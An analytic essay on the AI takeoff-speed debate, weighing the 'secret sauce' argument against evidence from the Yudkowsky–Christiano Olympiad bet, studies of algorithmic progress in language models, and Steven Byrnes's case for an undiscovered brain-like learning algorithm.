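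Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that an estimate has to start somewhere. If about one technology in 20 makes a huge jump, he would start at 5% and raise the figure for the atomic bomb on learning that it used new physics. He saw nothing comparable about AI that would make him raise it much. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued similarly that if ignorance alone justified more than 5%, he would have to say the same of countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise an industry, and few of them do. Bensinger was right that the facts about intelligence settle the matter, but a base rate is most useful when those facts are unknown, as they were to everyone in the discussion.

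### "A separate, additional miracle"

Shulman objected to the argument's timing. He expected AI to speed up AI research before AGI arrived, so an intelligence explosion would already be starting by ordinary means. He said that finding a secret sauce at exactly that moment, with no weaker predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle".

If the discovery is equally likely to come in any of the next 30 years, the chance that it comes in the year when AI begins to transform research is about 3%. But the two events aren't independent. If AI makes research ten times as fast, that year contains ten years' worth of discoveries, and the chance rises to about a third. The discovery would then come when AI was already powerful, contrary to the argument's claim that AI stays weak until someone finds the secret sauce.

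Bensinger denied that AGI and the intelligence explosion would be separate events. He used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to carry out long chains of reasoning about messy physical environments, as people do in science, and he argued that an AI with that ability could also do AI research. A reader asked whether this would still hold if AGI came from scaling up existing systems. Bensinger said he would still expect a leap once those systems could reason this way at all.

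His answer works if AI can't contribute much to AI research until it has general intelligence. If narrower systems can do a large part of the work first, Shulman's objection still holds. Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex for routine code. She also asked why the great innovation had to lie in the future, since it might have been the invention of neural networks or of the standard method for training them.

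Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that Yudkowsky's view was right. Shulman named a sharp break in the performance trends for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The break would have to come from a single discovery much bigger than the Transformer, not from more compute. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but did not predict that it would happen within the next three years.

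### The investment prediction

In 2021 Christiano estimated that research spending was about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware. He expected the total to reach something like trillions before takeoff. Google alone would spend hundreds of billions on automating AI research, and chip factories would expand so fast that they bid up the price of their inputs. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected regulation to block most of the profits that would justify such sums.

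Spending on data centres is now much closer to what Christiano expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, largely for AI, and early in 2026 they planned to invest well over $600 billion that year. Research spending is much smaller. OpenAI reportedly spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, a good part of it on compute. Even including every other laboratory, spending on AI research remained far below the trillions Christiano had in mind.

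So only part of the scenario that Yudkowsky called prohibited had come about, though that part fits Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. When Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would profit, Yudkowsky found this more plausible and said it was arguably happening already. Christiano had also agreed that investments of hundreds of billions would be enough to make it hard for one project to pull ahead.

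Christiano was wrong about who would profit. He expected competitors to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia to lose ground to other firms exposed to AI, but Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had reasonably asked how such a lead could last in a competitive industry.

The boom has so many people looking for better methods that any one team is less likely to find a large improvement everyone else has missed, which weakens the secret sauce argument. But the boom's data centres also supply the compute that the argument requires. A team that found a much better method in 2026 could immediately run it on a scale that no one could have bought in 2008.

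### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement that would be settled soon, about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal, under the usual time limits, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth.

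They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Without one, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%. The result would suggest to him that engineering effort and people's choices limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does. He did not think it would reveal much about "deep facts about intelligence", because both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the field had attracted little investment.

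In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a public prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as solving it would, but somewhat less.

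Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about new capabilities. On a difficulty scale used by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. The sixth problem was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI credited the new models with better reliability, since they wrote five complete proofs with only one submission each.

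Christiano had worried about this kind of luck in 2022, when he wrote that with four chances, one year's problems were fairly likely to be easy for machines. But Epoch AI was comparing the result with what people knew in early summer 2025, when a gold was no great surprise. AI had still advanced faster than Christiano expected in 2021, and faster than Yudkowsky's 16% would suggest. The prediction market had put the odds higher, at 58% when Christiano published the terms, before one trader bet it down to 40%.

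Yudkowsky won the bet, but his win doesn't show whether the gold medal came from a secret sauce, heavy spending, or many small improvements. The results just before the gold look more like a build-up than a single jump. AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and publicly available models were already solving some of the 2025 problems when the two laboratories announced their results.

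## Evidence from the era of large language models, 2017 to 2026

In 2021 nobody had good figures for how much AI progress came from a few large ideas and how much from many small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provided some for language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

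### The Transformer's slow payoff

They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. The gain can depend on the amount of compute used, so an invention may be worth more in a large training run than in a small one.

Their first experiments were ablations, which remove one component of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. They took a small Transformer and reverted five kinds of component, such as the optimiser and the method of encoding word order, to older versions. Most of the changes contributed less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the one for the Transformer itself, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over the previous design, but the actual improvement was only 7.9 times. Even including published estimates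 for inventions they didn't test, the total improvement was less than 100 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. Before 2017 the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates all the words to one another at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77 times for the largest training runs of 2017. By extending their curves to the compute of 2023, they estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much as an early Transformer.

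The other large contribution came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction by DeepMind. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to use most of their extra compute for bigger models. DeepMind found that they should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones, and by 2023 correcting it was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute.

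Everything else they counted multiplied the gain by 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the total gain, and the Transformer alone for 72%.

This result supports Yudkowsky more than Hanson, since one architectural idea outweighed all the small improvements combined. But the Transformer didn't cause a jump, because most of its advantage appeared only as developers bought more compute. The compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, the Transformer's lead over LSTMs widens by roughly 63% a year even if nobody changes the algorithm. The secret sauce argument depends on the insight producing its gains at once, and the compute for that did not exist in 2017.

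The Transformer would have brought a more abrupt gain if it had been discovered later. If researchers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and only then found it, they would have gained a factor of 352 at once, equal to about four years of growth in compute alone. That would be a large jump, but still well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be uncommon.

These numbers are rough. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest models of 2023 had many thousands of times more. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the figure of 352 considerably, and hardly anyone has tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data or many small inventions might explain the gap.

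### Algorithms, data and compute after 2023

Some of the best evidence for more recent years comes from the AI laboratories. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan also led the 2020 study whose advice the Chinchilla paper corrected. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model that OpenAI trained in 2022.

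Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) seem to contradict this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which uses "secret sauce" to mean a company's private techniques. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Private techniques mattered much more for small models, where the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did.

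The two accounts mostly cover different periods. The best model in Mertens and colleagues' data was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, and much of the progress Kaplan had in mind came later. Neither account supports a jump from one insight. If compute drives progress, that progress is smooth for the reasons Christiano gave, and fast algorithmic progress can come from many separate improvements.

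Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts the rate at about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One reader objected that the estimate partly reflects how inefficient some of the earlier models were.

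Growing compute can also inflate these figures, because scale-dependent methods give larger gains in larger runs. Davidson (2026) argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies compare each model with one only about a year older. In his invented example, the measured gain is 3x, but it would be 2.5x if compute were held fixed.

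Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient, and the two gains were mostly independent. This fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Patel and Han warned that careful selection of text probably matters less for large models, and that the newer designs were valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible.

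### Three candidate jumps

Averages over several years could hide a sudden advance. Three developments since 2024 look most like one.

The first is the reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes out long attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The effect was large. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's figures.

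Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, or about 20 months of growth if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. On broad measures, the switch looks like an increase in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from about April 2024, a few months before the reasoning model o1 appeared.

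The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may be the closest thing to a single big insight since the Transformer. It put OpenAI ahead for about a year before other companies used it too.

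The second candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Seven months is a small jump by historical standards, and the model's size may explain much of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew a chart of Anthropic's capability scores, treating Mythos as a new and larger family of models, and thought the scores fitted a jump when Mythos arrived followed by somewhat faster progress.

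The mathematics results of 2026 are a much bigger break. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On this measure, mathematics made over three decades of progress in half a year, which easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark. An Olympiad gold in 2025 had given some warning, but few people would have predicted these results from it.

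The cause of the break is less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. It was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in the previous five years.

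This could reflect a great discovery or a backlog of ordinary research. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, with surplus compute available. OpenAI's president had described the first of the new models in similar terms. If gw is right, a jump can come from many modest improvements that were delayed and then applied together.

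The choice of measure matters too. A famous problem is either solved or not, so a steady rise in ability can produce a burst of solutions once models reach the level that many such problems require. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment on Pachocki's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky has a point, because even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have revealed when models would solve famous mathematical problems.

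In 2021 Shulman said that a sharp break in AI's mathematical ability would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if it came from a single discovery much bigger than the Transformer. That break has since happened, but there is no public evidence that such a discovery caused it. The companies keep most of their methods private, so one can't rule out that possibility.

### The missing algorithm of the cortex

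This evidence would matter little to someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued for that view in June 2025, and his is the strongest current version of the secret sauce argument.

Byrnes thinks nearly all of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one general learning algorithm. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells. Like Yudkowsky, he infers that the design must be fairly simple because the genome is small, and that it is very general because of what people have achieved. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He thinks AI companies are making up for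 its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

He expects the algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Recursive self-improvement might shorten this, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

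Byrnes expects only a short interval between the first brain-like AI that can do valuable work language models can't and superintelligence. Language models became useful early because they absorb a great deal of human knowledge by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to do valuable work that language models can't. Any obstacle that would stop it short of superintelligence would probably have stopped it before that point too. Weak versions would therefore exist, but they would attract little money or attention.

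Christiano objects that if such a valuable method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes grants that potentially very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Judea Pearl's account of causation is simple in hindsight, yet statisticians were confused about the subject for decades. Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a hard problem may still have a short solution. That example has since become awkward for him, because AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and he had expected language models to play no larger part in finding the new algorithm than ordinary research tools like search engines.

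Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is among those who expect a slower takeoff than Byrnes does. The best reply to Byrnes is Christiano's old point that weaker versions of the algorithm would come first. A company with a large data centre could make an inefficient or incomplete version useful long before it ran on a gaming card, perhaps by combining it with a language model. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove and that allows impressive results while preventing superintelligence. He can't see what that would be, but researchers often find bottlenecks only when they reach them, as OpenAI apparently did with pretraining.

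Another reply is that several quite different designs, including Mamba, RWKV and an updated LSTM called xLSTM, roughly match the Transformer without clearly beating it. Perhaps all good learning algorithms run into similar limits, and the cortex is doing much the same thing as a language model. Or the limit may belong to the approach these designs share. They all learn mainly by predicting text, so their similar results are weak evidence about a system that learns in another way.

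The claim about the gaming card is the weakest part of the argument. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. The comparison is crude, since a program might not need to store every connection, but Byrnes's figure rests mainly on his own views about what the brain computes. A more expensive system would still be worrying. By rough estimates, a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and a training run of that size cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

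In February 2026, Byrnes drew on Gundlach and colleagues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to estimate that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, total less than a tenfold gain. He takes this as mild support for a sudden takeoff, because it suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a new method. If progress normally required thousands of small improvements, his estimate of 30 person-years would be far too low.

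This is a fair use of the evidence, and he is modest about how much one case can prove. But in the same study, the Transformer's advantage was small at first and grew with compute, while Byrnes's argument requires an algorithm that is far better even on cheap hardware. He says that brain-like AI, unlike language models, would need little compute and no large store of human text. If so, we can't infer much from the history of language models about how quickly it would improve.

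Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models is easier to check. In 2025 he wrote that their power came almost entirely from imitation, which naturally limited them to existing human knowledge. In 2026 they went beyond that limit in at least one field, mathematics, probably because a computer can check proofs and so provide endless practice. Byrnes's own test was whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, a task where feedback is slow and much harder to automate. He estimated that the new kind of AI was roughly 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds, so a lack of visible progress is little evidence against him.
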